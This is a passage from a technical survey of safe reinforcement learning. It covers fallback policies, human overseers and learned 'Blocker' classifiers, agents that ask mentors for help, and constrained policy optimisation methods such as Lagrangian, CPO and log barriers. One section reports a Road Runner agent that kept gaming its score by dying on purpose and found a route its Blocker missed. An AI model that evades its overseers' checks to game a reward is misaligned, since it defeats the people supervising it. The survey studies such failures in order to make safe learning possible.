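At step 6 the proposed action fails the test, so the car has to give up its attempt and switch to the fallback. It can do so within the budget because the test at step 5 already included the cost of following the fallback from step 6 onward. Each passed test therefore guarantees that the car can switch at the next step without exceeding the budget. This guarantee is the core of the proof. It doesn't cover step 0, which has no earlier test, so the fallback must be safe from the start.

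Suppose 2 of the 5 points of future cost at step 6 came from the uncertainty penalty. If later episodes halve the uncertainty, the future cost falls to 4 and the total is 4.72, so the learning policy may continue past the point where it previously had to stop. The agent therefore explores more as it learns, without computing a set of safe states.

The guarantee can be very conservative. The λ in the proof grows with the size of the costs, the discount factor and the number of state variables. For a system with four state variables, costs of at most 1, γ = 0.99, noise of 0.1 and a confidence multiplier of 2, λ is about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would add almost 6 to the estimated cost. Wendl and colleagues tried several values of λ on a pole-balancing task and found that higher values made the agent keep to its budget more reliably but earn less reward.

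The rule limits the expected cost of each episode but does not make every state safe, so it still allows a rare crash. Wendl and colleagues name two open problems, enforcing limits on particular states with high probability and learning from one continuous run without restarts.

### Training in a model that ends at the switch

The learning policy trains inside the learned model, where it can do no harm. Whenever an action would trigger the fallback in reality, the simulated run ends, and the policy receives the lowest total reward that the fallback could earn from that state on. Suppose the fallback would earn at least 20 from a narrow gap between tyres. If the policy can find a safe way round worth 35, it learns to take it instead of triggering the fallback, but if its best alternative is worth 15, handing over is better.

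This removes the constraint from training, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise reward in the modified model. In a version without these endings, the policy received no signal that it was triggering the fallback, and it failed to reach the best safe performance when the most rewarding policy was unsafe. SAILR also ends runs at the switch, but its designer has to choose the ending's reward by hand.

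With high probability, SOOPER keeps its expected cost within budget in all N episodes, and its regret over those episodes is at most of the order of

$$\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}$$

where Γ measures how much the data could still reveal about the dynamics. If Γ stayed constant, a hundred times as many episodes would give only ten times the regret, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. Γ usually grows, though, and if it grows as fast as the seventh root of N, the bound rises in proportion to N and no longer shows that the agent improves. For smooth dynamics Γ grows slowly enough. The earlier guarantee for ActSafe covered only the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor rewards during exploration, whereas this bound covers the rewards earned along the way.

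Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking robots and a race car. They trained each fallback policy under different dynamics from those it would face during learning, for example with a different pole length or motor strength. SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout training on all five tasks and achieved at least as much reward as any other method that stayed within budget. It also stayed within budget when they added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, a case the theory does not cover. They averaged cost over 128 runs, so single runs may have exceeded the budget.

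They then let a remote-controlled race car learn on the real track, with a goal behind three tyres. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy, so slow collisions cost less than fast ones. With a fallback from a simulator, the car roughly doubled its reward and kept its average cost within the budget in every round of training in all five repetitions. In a second experiment, the fallback came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, about ten minutes, and the car again improved without exceeding the budget.

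### Where fallbacks come from and how they fail

A fallback policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data may be unsafe on the real system, so Wendl and colleagues train theirs pessimistically. In a simulator, they vary the physical properties and add a penalty wherever the variants produce different next states. With recorded data, they penalise actions for which the model is uncertain, mostly those that the data do not cover.

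A simpler fallback is a fixed rule such as "brake". Wendl and colleagues compared braking with a trained fallback policy on a navigation task after halving the size of the goal. Braking kept the robot within its budget, but the robot learned more slowly than with the trained fallback, which also collects useful data because it keeps heading for the goal after it takes over. Policies that started from scratch did not learn the task within 200 episodes with either fallback.

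In a working plant, the obvious choice for the fallback policy is the controller that already runs it. Dalal and colleagues give the cooling unit of a data centre as an example of a system whose critical constraints must never be violated. Suppose the air may not exceed 27°C, and it warms by another 2 degrees after the old controller takes over, before the extra cooling has an effect. The learning policy must then hand over control at 25°C. If the old controller has always kept the air near 22°C, its records contain no recovery from 25°C, however many years they cover. With a worn pump, the air might warm by 3 degrees instead of 2 and reach 28°C, even if the handover happened at 25°C as planned.

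A weak fallback therefore mainly limits exploration, as in the turbine experiment, whereas overrating a fallback makes training less safe because the switch comes too late. In SOOPER, the problem can persist even after the agent has discovered the error. Suppose the designers believe that the fallback has an expected cost of 4 per episode, within the budget of 5, but the true figure is 8. As data accumulate, the estimate rises above 5, and the learning policy's actions may fail the test at the first step. The rule then gives control to the fallback for the whole episode, at an expected cost of 8, because no other policy is available.

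Wendl and colleagues tested three fallbacks with different degrees of caution on one task. The agent stayed within its budget and reached the same final performance with all three. But they had made each fallback cautious enough for the mismatch it would face, so the experiment shows that SOOPER tolerates an overcautious fallback but doesn't show what happens with an unsafe one.

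## Human intervention and asking for help

Sometimes only a person can tell which actions are dangerous, but they cannot write this knowledge down as a model, a cost function or a fallback policy. They can still supply it during training by watching the agent and blocking dangerous actions, or by answering when the agent asks for help. Watching takes a lot of human time, while asking works only if the agent can tell when it needs help.

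### Blocking by hand, then by classifier

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a human overseer watch an agent learn three Atari games. The overseer saw every frame and the agent's proposed action. If the action was about to cause a catastrophe, the overseer replaced it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty instead of its reward. A catastrophe was anything the overseer would not accept even at the start of training, and nobody had to define it formally.

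A neural network called the *Blocker* then learned from these decisions to predict which actions the person would block. Once it did well on decisions it had not seen in training, it replaced the person permanently. Because a missed catastrophe is worse than a needless intervention, the researchers could start with a Blocker that stopped many harmless actions and relax it until the agent could learn the game.

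Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about four and a half hours at the start of training, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. The agent then played at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours under the Blocker. Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose one for each game:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
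| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Road Runner result is a fiftyfold improvement, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames.

For comparison, another agent received the penalties but was free to take catastrophic actions once the human phase ended. Its catastrophe rate fell but never settled at zero. In Pong, the agent seems to have forgotten what it learned in the forbidden zone, because it rarely went there and later learning gradually overwrote it. A fully trained agent still attempted a catastrophe in about 1.2% of episodes while it continued to learn. When the researchers switched off learning, the rate dropped to 0.3%, and when they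 also removed the randomness from its actions, it dropped to zero. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs the Blocker even after it has mastered the game.

The Pong Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for entering the zone. The Road Runner Blocker was less robust. In that game, an agent can raise its score by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to get. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, which chases it. The Blocker failed to block this, probably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level without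 oversight.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels for the 20,000 frames used to train the Blocker. After retraining, the death rate fell to a twentieth of its previous level, so a small number of human errors had apparently caused most of the deaths.

### How much watching a harder task needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

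$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t_human is the time a person needs for one observation, N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations for each such example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 examples and 166 observations, which gives about 4.4 hours.

The estimate depends heavily on ρ, the fraction of observations in which the agent attempts a catastrophe. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. At that rate from the start, the overseer would have needed 110 days to collect the same 120 examples. An agent that is safer or learns faster can therefore increase the overseer's work. The problem is worse when the agent takes a long time to reach some of the dangers. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agents of 2017 might have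 needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge to fall from, and the paper puts the overseer's time at a year or more. At 0.8 seconds per frame, the overseer would need two and a half years of continuous work.

One remedy is for the agent to look for catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. Another is to call the person only when the agent approaches a dangerous or unfamiliar area, but then the program that decides when to call must never miss a new danger.

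Robotics researchers have divided this work in several ways. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, while ThriftyDAgger bases the decision on how new and how risky a situation is. HIL-SERL stores the person's corrections both as demonstrations and as ordinary training data. In most such systems, the operator still has to watch, choose when to intervene and supply the correct action. UniIntervene++ trains a second agent alongside the first to do all three, with human takeover as a fallback. Because the second agent is learning too, human takeover matters most early in training.

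Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained an agent to recognise and avoid states it cannot get out of, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. If the agent enters such a state anyway, it asks for help. In simulated control tasks, it needed fewer interventions than earlier methods. Because the agent asks only after the mistake, the method is acceptable when mistakes do little harm, as with a dropped object, but does not prevent serious ones such as a car crash.

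### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that can ask an advisor to act for it. The agent has a single run without restarts, in an environment that may contain *traps*, states that permanently reduce the reward it can earn. At each step, it either acts itself or delegates to the advisor. When it delegates, it observes the advisor's action and the result.

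The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have a probability above some ε of choosing an action that is best in the long run. The second condition is so weak that, if all actions are safe, even an advisor that picks at random can meet it. The agent can therefore learn to do much better than its advisor.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. Suppose a rover comes to a fork. Under one hypothesis, the left road ends in a crater and the advising engineer would never take it. Under the other, both roads are safe and the engineer might take either. While the first hypothesis remains plausible, the rover delegates to the engineer before going left. If the engineer then drives left, the first hypothesis must be false, and the rover can take that road in future without asking.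 In general, the agent treats an action as safe once the advisor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. The agent also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable, with a small risk of dropping the true one.

Kosoy measures the length of the task by the horizon H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and with high probability the number of delegations grows at most in proportion to H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the number of delegations rises tenfold, and the bound on the share of reward the agent loses falls to a tenth.

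The constants in these bounds are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss until the horizon reaches about 32 million steps, even if the theorem's unspecified constant is only 1. The proof also covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses, and it assumes that the true environment is one of the hypotheses.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

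Cohen and Hutter drop the finite list in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent considers a countable set of world models, which can be large enough to include every environment a computer program can describe. It ranks the models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a fraction β of its belief, for example 95%. From this set M^β, it computes the policy

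$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in M^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

where V is the value of policy π in world ν. The agent thus chooses the policy with the best worst case.

An agent that plans for the worst case would explore very little, so it can let a mentor choose the action. To decide whether to do so, it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. The mentor acts if, under these two models, it would earn more than the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin. The mentor also acts if that worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

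Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking for help approaches zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor rather than just imitate it. For example, if a mentor chooses between two actions by flipping a coin and one gives twice the reward, the agent ends up taking the better one more than half the time.

Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before, provided a program can detect it within certain limits on time and memory. With a probability of at least

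$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

the agent never causes E for the first time by its own action. Here w(μ) is the agent's initial belief in the true world μ. The proof uses a second world that is identical to μ until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. The constant c_E is the initial belief in this second world relative to μ. Until E happens, no observation can distinguish the two worlds, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps taking the second one into account and avoids E. The designers do not have to know what E is. This could cover a type of accident that nobody has thought of.

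The required pessimism can be extreme. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. Having the mentor choose every action for a period before the agent begins to act can relax this requirement by raising the agent's belief in the true world.

The theorem holds even if the mentor is unsafe, but it does not protect against the mentor's actions. If the mentor causes an accident and rewards continue, the agent has evidence against the world in which that accident ends all reward, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid causing the same accident. The agent can also be computed only for very simple sets of models, and the results on its performance and on asking for help have no time bound.

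### Transferring advice between similar states

An agent in the real world almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so it must apply advice about one state to others. Plaut and colleagues make this precise with an assumption they call *local generalization*. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let π^m(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′,

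$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

so advice for s′ is almost as good in s if the states are close. Suppose a medical system has asked about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray and now sees one of 3.1 mm. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, using the earlier advice adds at most one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe.

This assumption alone does not remove the need for constant help. Consider an example in which each situation is a number from 0 to 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In every section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other has at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe. Advice about one section gives no information about the others. An agent that faces a million random situations and asks for help 1,000 times gets no advice in at least 9,000 sections, where it can only guess. It will choose the risky action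 about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

Learning safely from a mentor is easier if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts what the mentor would do. The agent then looks at the states where it previously asked for help because they were unfamiliar, and where the mentor took the predicted action. If the nearest of these is more than a distance ε from the current state, the agent asks for help. Otherwise it follows its prediction. It also asks at random times, which improves its predictions.

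The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one to Lε. Suppose states have one dimension, L is 1, and the mentor's policy is so simple that an agent told every correct answer would make at most one mistake. For a run of a million steps, the algorithm sets ε to 0.001 and asks about 32,000 random questions. The expected number of mistakes is then at most 32, and together they add at most 3.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. For a trillion steps, ε is a millionth, and the expected number of mistakes rises to at most 1,000, but their combined risk is at most 0.1 percentage points. The total risk falls because the algorithm is given the run's length in advance and sets a smaller ε for a longer run, which makes it stricter about which states count as familiar.

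Plaut and colleagues prove that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an environment with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no restarts. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and then makes separate choices. The result also requires that similar advice lead to similar next states.

Both the regret and the number of questions grow at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms, where T is the number of steps and n the number of dimensions of the state. This is *sublinear*, meaning that the average per step approaches zero. How fast it does so depends on n:

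| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, 1 million steps | 1 trillion steps | Steps needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.1% | 100 million |
| 3 | 18% | 3.2% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 28% | 10⁴⁴ |

A machine that makes ten decisions a second would take about four months to complete 100 million steps and about 32 million years to complete 10¹⁶. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions, since the agent would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

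### What the helper must get right

All of these results depend on the mentor's own safety. Kosoy's result requires an advisor who never enters a trap, so a surgeon who makes one fatal error in 10,000 operations does not qualify. In Plaut and colleagues' setting, the agent is only about as safe as its mentor. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe.

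The theory also assumes that the environment pauses until the agent gets an answer. In Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiment, the overseer needed 0.8 seconds per observation. In that time, the car from the earlier examples covers 16 metres at 20 m/s. It needs another 40 metres to stop, so the overseer must see the danger while the car is at least 56 metres from the wall. The Atari experiment avoided this difficulty by slowing the game and using only catastrophes that the agent could still prevent at the last moment. When actions can be delayed, as in many computer tasks, Saunders and colleagues suggest that the program hold back anything unfamiliar until a person has checked it.

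An overseer who blocks actions must also be able to recognise dangerous ones, a skill that a mentor who demonstrates actions may not need. Cohen and Hutter warn that a person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if that person would never carry it out. An experienced operator might run a plant safely for years out of habit, yet approve an unusual and dangerous series of valve settings because each one looks harmless. Asking the operator what to do next avoids this problem, since the operator only has to act as usual, without explaining why.

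The agent must then recognise when it needs to ask. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure perfectly how far a new state is from earlier ones, but they describe the equivalent task of detecting unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem. The distance must also reflect differences in danger. If the risk of cancer jumped at exactly 3 mm, spots of 3 and 3.1 mm would have to count as very different, although they look almost the same. In Road Runner, by contrast, the agent's position in the corner of the screen looked quite different from the others, and a program that detected this could have called the overseer back. The Blocker had no such check and let the agent die.

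## Constraining each policy update

Some methods control how the policy changes rather than checking each action the way a filter or human overseer does. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the learning algorithm then searches for a better policy whose expected total cost stays within a set limit. These methods need no model of the dangers and work with large neural networks, but most of them learn about costs only by incurring them.

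### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method puts a price on cost. It maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

where J_r is the expected reward, J_c the expected cost, d the budget and λ the price, called the *multiplier*. A fixed multiplier is an ordinary penalty and is hard to choose. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried several on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but was supposed to stay inside a narrower region. With a multiplier of 1, the robot pursued the reward and ran up huge costs. With a multiplier of 5, it avoided costs and never learned to earn any reward.

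The Lagrangian method therefore adjusts the multiplier after every batch:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left\{0,\; \lambda_k + \alpha\,\big(J_c(\pi_k) - d\big)\right\}$$

The multiplier rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under, at a speed set by the learning rate α.

This rule raises the multiplier only after the policy has exceeded its cost limit. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, α is 0.01 and the multiplier starts at 0. The agent discovers a short cut that brings more reward but has a cost of 125 per episode, and the short cut remains the better choice until the multiplier reaches 5. The excess of 100 raises the multiplier by 1 per update, so the agent keeps using the short cut for five batches. With 30 episodes in a batch, it runs 150 episodes at five times the permitted cost. If the policy then takes a few more updates to change, the multiplier climbs past 5 and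 the agent gives up more reward than necessary. Once the cost is below 25, the multiplier falls until the short cut becomes the better choice again.

Starting with a high multiplier helps only for a while. Achiam and colleagues set it to 1,000 for their simplest robot, which kept to its limit but could lose a lot of reward. The multiplier also falls while the agent is safe, and the agent may later learn a new behaviour faster than the multiplier can rise again. The four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and quickly exceeded the limit. In theory, the method guarantees only that the final policy meets the constraint.

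PPOPID, one refinement that Tomilin and colleagues tested, sets the multiplier with a proportional–integral–derivative controller, which also responds to how fast the cost is changing. If the cost per episode climbs from 5 to 20, the controller can raise the multiplier before the policy reaches the budget of 25, but it cannot react in time to a sudden jump from 5 to 125.

### Constrained policy optimization

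Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, calculates a new multiplier from scratch at every update. Using data from the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[A_r(s,a)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c(s,a)\right] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The *advantages* A_r and A_c measure how much more reward or cost an action brings than the current policy would on average from the same state. The expectations combine states that the current policy visits with actions that the new policy would choose. The first condition thus predicts the new policy's cost before the agent runs it.

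The second condition limits how far the policy can move. D̄_KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. The policies within the limit δ form the *trust region*. With δ = 0.01, a policy that chooses between two actions with equal probability can shift to about 57% and 43%.

The trust region is necessary because the method predicts the cost of each changed action as if the agent then returned to its old policy. Suppose a rover falls off a ledge only if it turns towards the ledge three times in a row, and its policy makes each turn with 10% probability. It then falls in 0.1% of episodes. If an update raises the probability of each turn to 14%, the method predicts falls in 0.22% of episodes, and the true figure is 0.27%. Without the trust region, an update could raise the probability to 50%, and the method would predict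 falls in 1.3% of episodes when the true figure is 12.5%.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where ε_C is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state, taken as an absolute value. The same term made the bound for conservative safety critics so loose. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_C = 0.1, the permitted excess is

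$$\frac{0.1414 \times 0.99 \times 0.1}{0.0001} \approx 140$$

If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total cost above 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. With a budget of 25, the theorem guarantees only that the cost is at most 165, which is true of every policy.

Most of this weakness comes from the square of 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the permitted excess would be about 1.3 out of a possible total of 10. Reducing the excess to 1 at γ = 0.99, with the same ε_C, would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller. The advantage ε_C also shrinks as the steps get shorter, so a somewhat larger δ might be enough, but training would still be very slow. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably keeps every policy within the budget if the first one is. They chose the trust region instead because the exact update's steps would be too small to be practical.

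The practical algorithm adds further errors because it treats the reward and cost as linear functions of the network's weights and estimates everything from a sample of episodes. Before accepting an update, it checks the predicted cost and shrinks the update if necessary. If a bad update has put the policy so far over the cost limit that no allowed update satisfies the constraint, the algorithm ignores reward for one update and only lowers the cost. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin called *cost shaping*, which increases the cost of each time step by the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon. A model learned during training estimates this probability.

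In the CPO experiments, three kinds of robot ran in circles within a limited region or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the average cost close to the limit on every task, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or undershot it. Cost shaping almost completely made up for the approximation errors. The bound is therefore much more pessimistic than these results, but the theory doesn't guarantee similar results on other tasks.

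### Safety Gym and its successors

Results were worse on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. Its 18 constrained tasks combine three robots (a simple point, a car and the four-legged Doggo) with three jobs and two levels of difficulty. The robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding some mix of danger zones, fragile vases, pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. The layout changes every episode, so the agent cannot memorise a safe route.

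Ray and colleagues gave each unsafe step a cost of 1 and set a budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The point and car robots trained for ten million steps. An agent that used exactly its budget throughout would therefore meet the constraint and still take 250,000 unsafe steps. The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that the unconstrained algorithm PPO scores 1:

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above budget | Cost rate over all of training |
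|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

This reversed the 2017 result. The Lagrangian methods came close to their budget by the end, while CPO's overshoot was more than half that of unconstrained PPO. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's overshoot to its approximation errors and infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones. They also left out the cost shaping used in the earlier version of CPO, which may have made CPO look worse than it did then.

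The Lagrangian methods were safer but lost most of the reward. On the Doggo tasks, PPO with a Lagrangian earned almost no reward, and the TRPO version earned about 5% as much as unconstrained PPO, although the unconstrained algorithms learned to walk well. Across all tasks, both Lagrangian methods still took about a quarter as many unsafe steps as PPO per unit of training. Ray and colleagues attribute these remaining unsafe steps to a basic limit of model-free methods without stored experience, which have to keep running into danger to learn about it. They expected better results from methods that use a model or a memory.

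Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced *Safety-Gymnasium*, a successor to Safety Gym with more robots, tasks for several agents at once, more realistic camera images and a pair of robotic hands. They compared 16 algorithms on 54 environments. Like Ray and colleagues, they trace CPO's occasional bad updates to its approximations. Newer algorithms such as FOCOPS and CUP solve the constrained problem in ways that rely less on these approximations.

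Tomilin and colleagues ran a more extensive comparison in 2026. Their suite runs entirely on graphics processors, up to 200 times faster than older suites, so they could train most configurations with ten random seeds, where Ray and colleagues had used three. They tested seven methods that take costs into account. One of them, CRPO, has no multiplier and instead updates the policy to raise reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and to lower cost when it is not. No method was best across all eight tasks, and agents that learned from camera images largely failed to find safe policies.

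### Log barriers

A Lagrangian multiplier responds to the budget only when the policy has crossed it. A *log barrier* pushes back earlier, and more strongly the closer the policy gets. With m_i(θ) as the remaining margin for constraint i, where θ stands for the policy's weights, the algorithm maximises

$$V_r(\theta) + \eta \sum_i \log m_i(\theta)$$

The derivative of log m is 1/m, so the gradient of each margin m_i is weighted by η/m_i. For η = 0.1, the weight is 0.1 at a margin of 1 and 10 at a margin of 0.01. Steps must also be short enough that the policy cannot cross the boundary. A common rule limits each update to using up at most half of any margin. Starting from 0.4, the margin could fall to 0.2, then 0.1, then 0.05, but never reach zero.

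*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models that learn from people's judgments. The model should become more helpful while its average harmlessness stays above a threshold. The algorithm receives no numerical scores for either quantity, so it has to estimate both from yes-or-no answers.

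The algorithm first generates a set of responses and asks evaluators whether each one is harmless enough. It assumes a known relation between a response's margin and the probability of a yes, which lets it estimate the margin from the share of yes answers. Under the standard choice, the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 0 gives 50% and a margin of 0.4 gives about 60%. The algorithm averages the margin over the responses and subtracts the width of a confidence interval, so an estimate of 0.40 with a width of 0.05 counts as 0.35. Using the lower value makes the barrier push harder and the steps shorter.

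The algorithm then tries many slightly altered policies, and evaluators compare their responses with the originals to find out which change would help. People read the text these altered policies produce, so they have to be safe too. Under the new theorem, with high probability, every policy in the main sequence keeps a margin of at least cη and every altered policy keeps at least half of that. Ni and Kamgarpour proved a similar result for log barriers in 2025, but according to Chen and colleagues, it covers only the main sequence and requires rewards and costs that the agent can observe.

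The constant c shrinks exponentially with the number of constraints. Under the most favourable values the theorem allows, it is about 0.08 for one constraint and 0.00001 for three. The algorithm must estimate the margins with an error smaller than this floor, so each added constraint makes the guarantee much harder to obtain. The proof also requires a starting policy with a known positive margin, limits on how fast the policy's behaviour can change with its weights, and, near any boundary, a direction that improves all the constraints that are close to being violated.

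Chen and colleagues compared their algorithm with a Lagrangian-type method that also learns from human answers. One experiment used a small artificial problem with six states, three actions and three constraints. In the other, they trained an existing language model with three billion parameters:

| Experiment | Lagrangian type: policies over the limit | Worst margin | Log barrier: policies over the limit | Worst margin |
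|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small problem, low noise | 66.6% | −0.118 | 0% | +0.052 |
| Small problem, high noise | 68.9% | −0.179 | 0% | +0.048 |
| Language model | 43.5% | −0.51 | 0% | +0.025 |

With the barrier, the language model's helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74, less than with the Lagrangian-type method, which reached 2.94, or 2.86 on average if only its safe policies are counted.

Real use is still far off. Chen and colleagues simulated the human answers with two scoring models, froze the language model, and trained just eight additional parameters. Even so, with 256 simulated evaluators per question, a run of 300 updates requires more than 150 million answers. The theoretical requirement includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of trained parameters, so doubling that number multiplies the term by 32.

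The guarantee applies to the average over all responses, so a model that is very harmless on most prompts can satisfy it and still give dangerous instructions on a few.

### Small problems with a known safe policy

When an environment has few enough states, an algorithm can keep a list of all the models that fit its data and check a policy against each one before the agent runs it. *AlwaysSafe* (Simão, Jansen and Spaan, 2021) does this for agents that must stay within a budget on average, starting from the first episode. It assumes that an expert supplies an abstract model containing only what matters for safety. For a warehouse robot, this model might include the robot's position and speed but leave out which parcels it carries and where they have to go.

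The algorithm uses this model to compute an abstract policy that is safe in the real environment but may earn little reward, because the model ignores much of what the reward depends on. It then looks for a better policy. Suppose the budget is 5. A policy planned for a cost of 5 under the best estimate might cost 8 under another model that fits the data, so the algorithm lowers the target to 3 and plans again. If the worst case is now 5.5, it lowers the target to 2.5, where the worst case might be 4.8, which is within the budget. When no target works, the agent runs the abstract policy and collects more data, which rules out some of the models.

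Simão and colleagues tested the method on a grid world with a cost for walking close to a cliff. The agent never exceeded its budget and eventually learned the optimal policy. OptCMDP, an algorithm that is optimistic about both reward and safety, broke the constraint in early episodes. Where safety and reward favored the same actions, the safety model also sped up learning by excluding poor ones.

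DOPE (2022) starts from a policy, supplied by the designer, whose expected cost is known to be strictly below the budget, so it doesn't need a separate safety model. The agent follows that policy at first. Later it plans with an inflated estimate of cost and an optimistic estimate of reward, so it explores promising actions only as far as the inflated cost stays within the budget. It can start exploring once the error in its cost estimates is smaller than the gap between the known policy's cost and the budget. If that policy has a cost of 4 and the budget is 5, the estimates have to be accurate to within about 1 point. If the cost is 4.9, they have to be ten times as accurate, which takes about a hundred times as much data. SOOPER, described earlier, also starts from a safe policy and extends this kind of guarantee to continuous systems.

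### Towards a limit at every step

All these guarantees are averages over episodes. *State augmentation*, which Sootla and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes them stricter by including the remaining budget for the episode in the agent's observation. The agent can then take a risky short cut when it has 20 of its 25 points left and slow down when it has 1. A policy without this information has to act the same way in both cases. Once the budget is gone, the agent receives a penalty in place of its reward, so it learns to keep the total within the limit in every episode. But it learns this by running out of budget during training, so the method is suited to producing a safe final policy, not to keeping training safe. It also lets the agent use all 25 points in a single accident.

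*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) combines the running total with CPO. It limits the *value at risk*, the cost that only a chosen small share of episodes may exceed. It bounds this value using the average and standard deviation of the cost. By Cantelli's inequality, at most a fraction 1/(1 + k²) of episodes can have a cost more than k standard deviations above the average, whatever the distribution. If the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 2, a cost of 25 is ten standard deviations above the average, so at most about 1% of episodes can exceed it.

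State-wise constrained policy optimization (SCPO) focuses on the cost of the worst step in an episode. It includes the highest cost so far as part of the state and counts only increases in that maximum. If the costs in an episode are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the increases are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9, the cost of the worst step. This turns a limit on the worst step into a limit on a sum, which CPO can handle. But SCPO still limits only the expected value of that sum, so many harmless episodes can offset a disastrous one.

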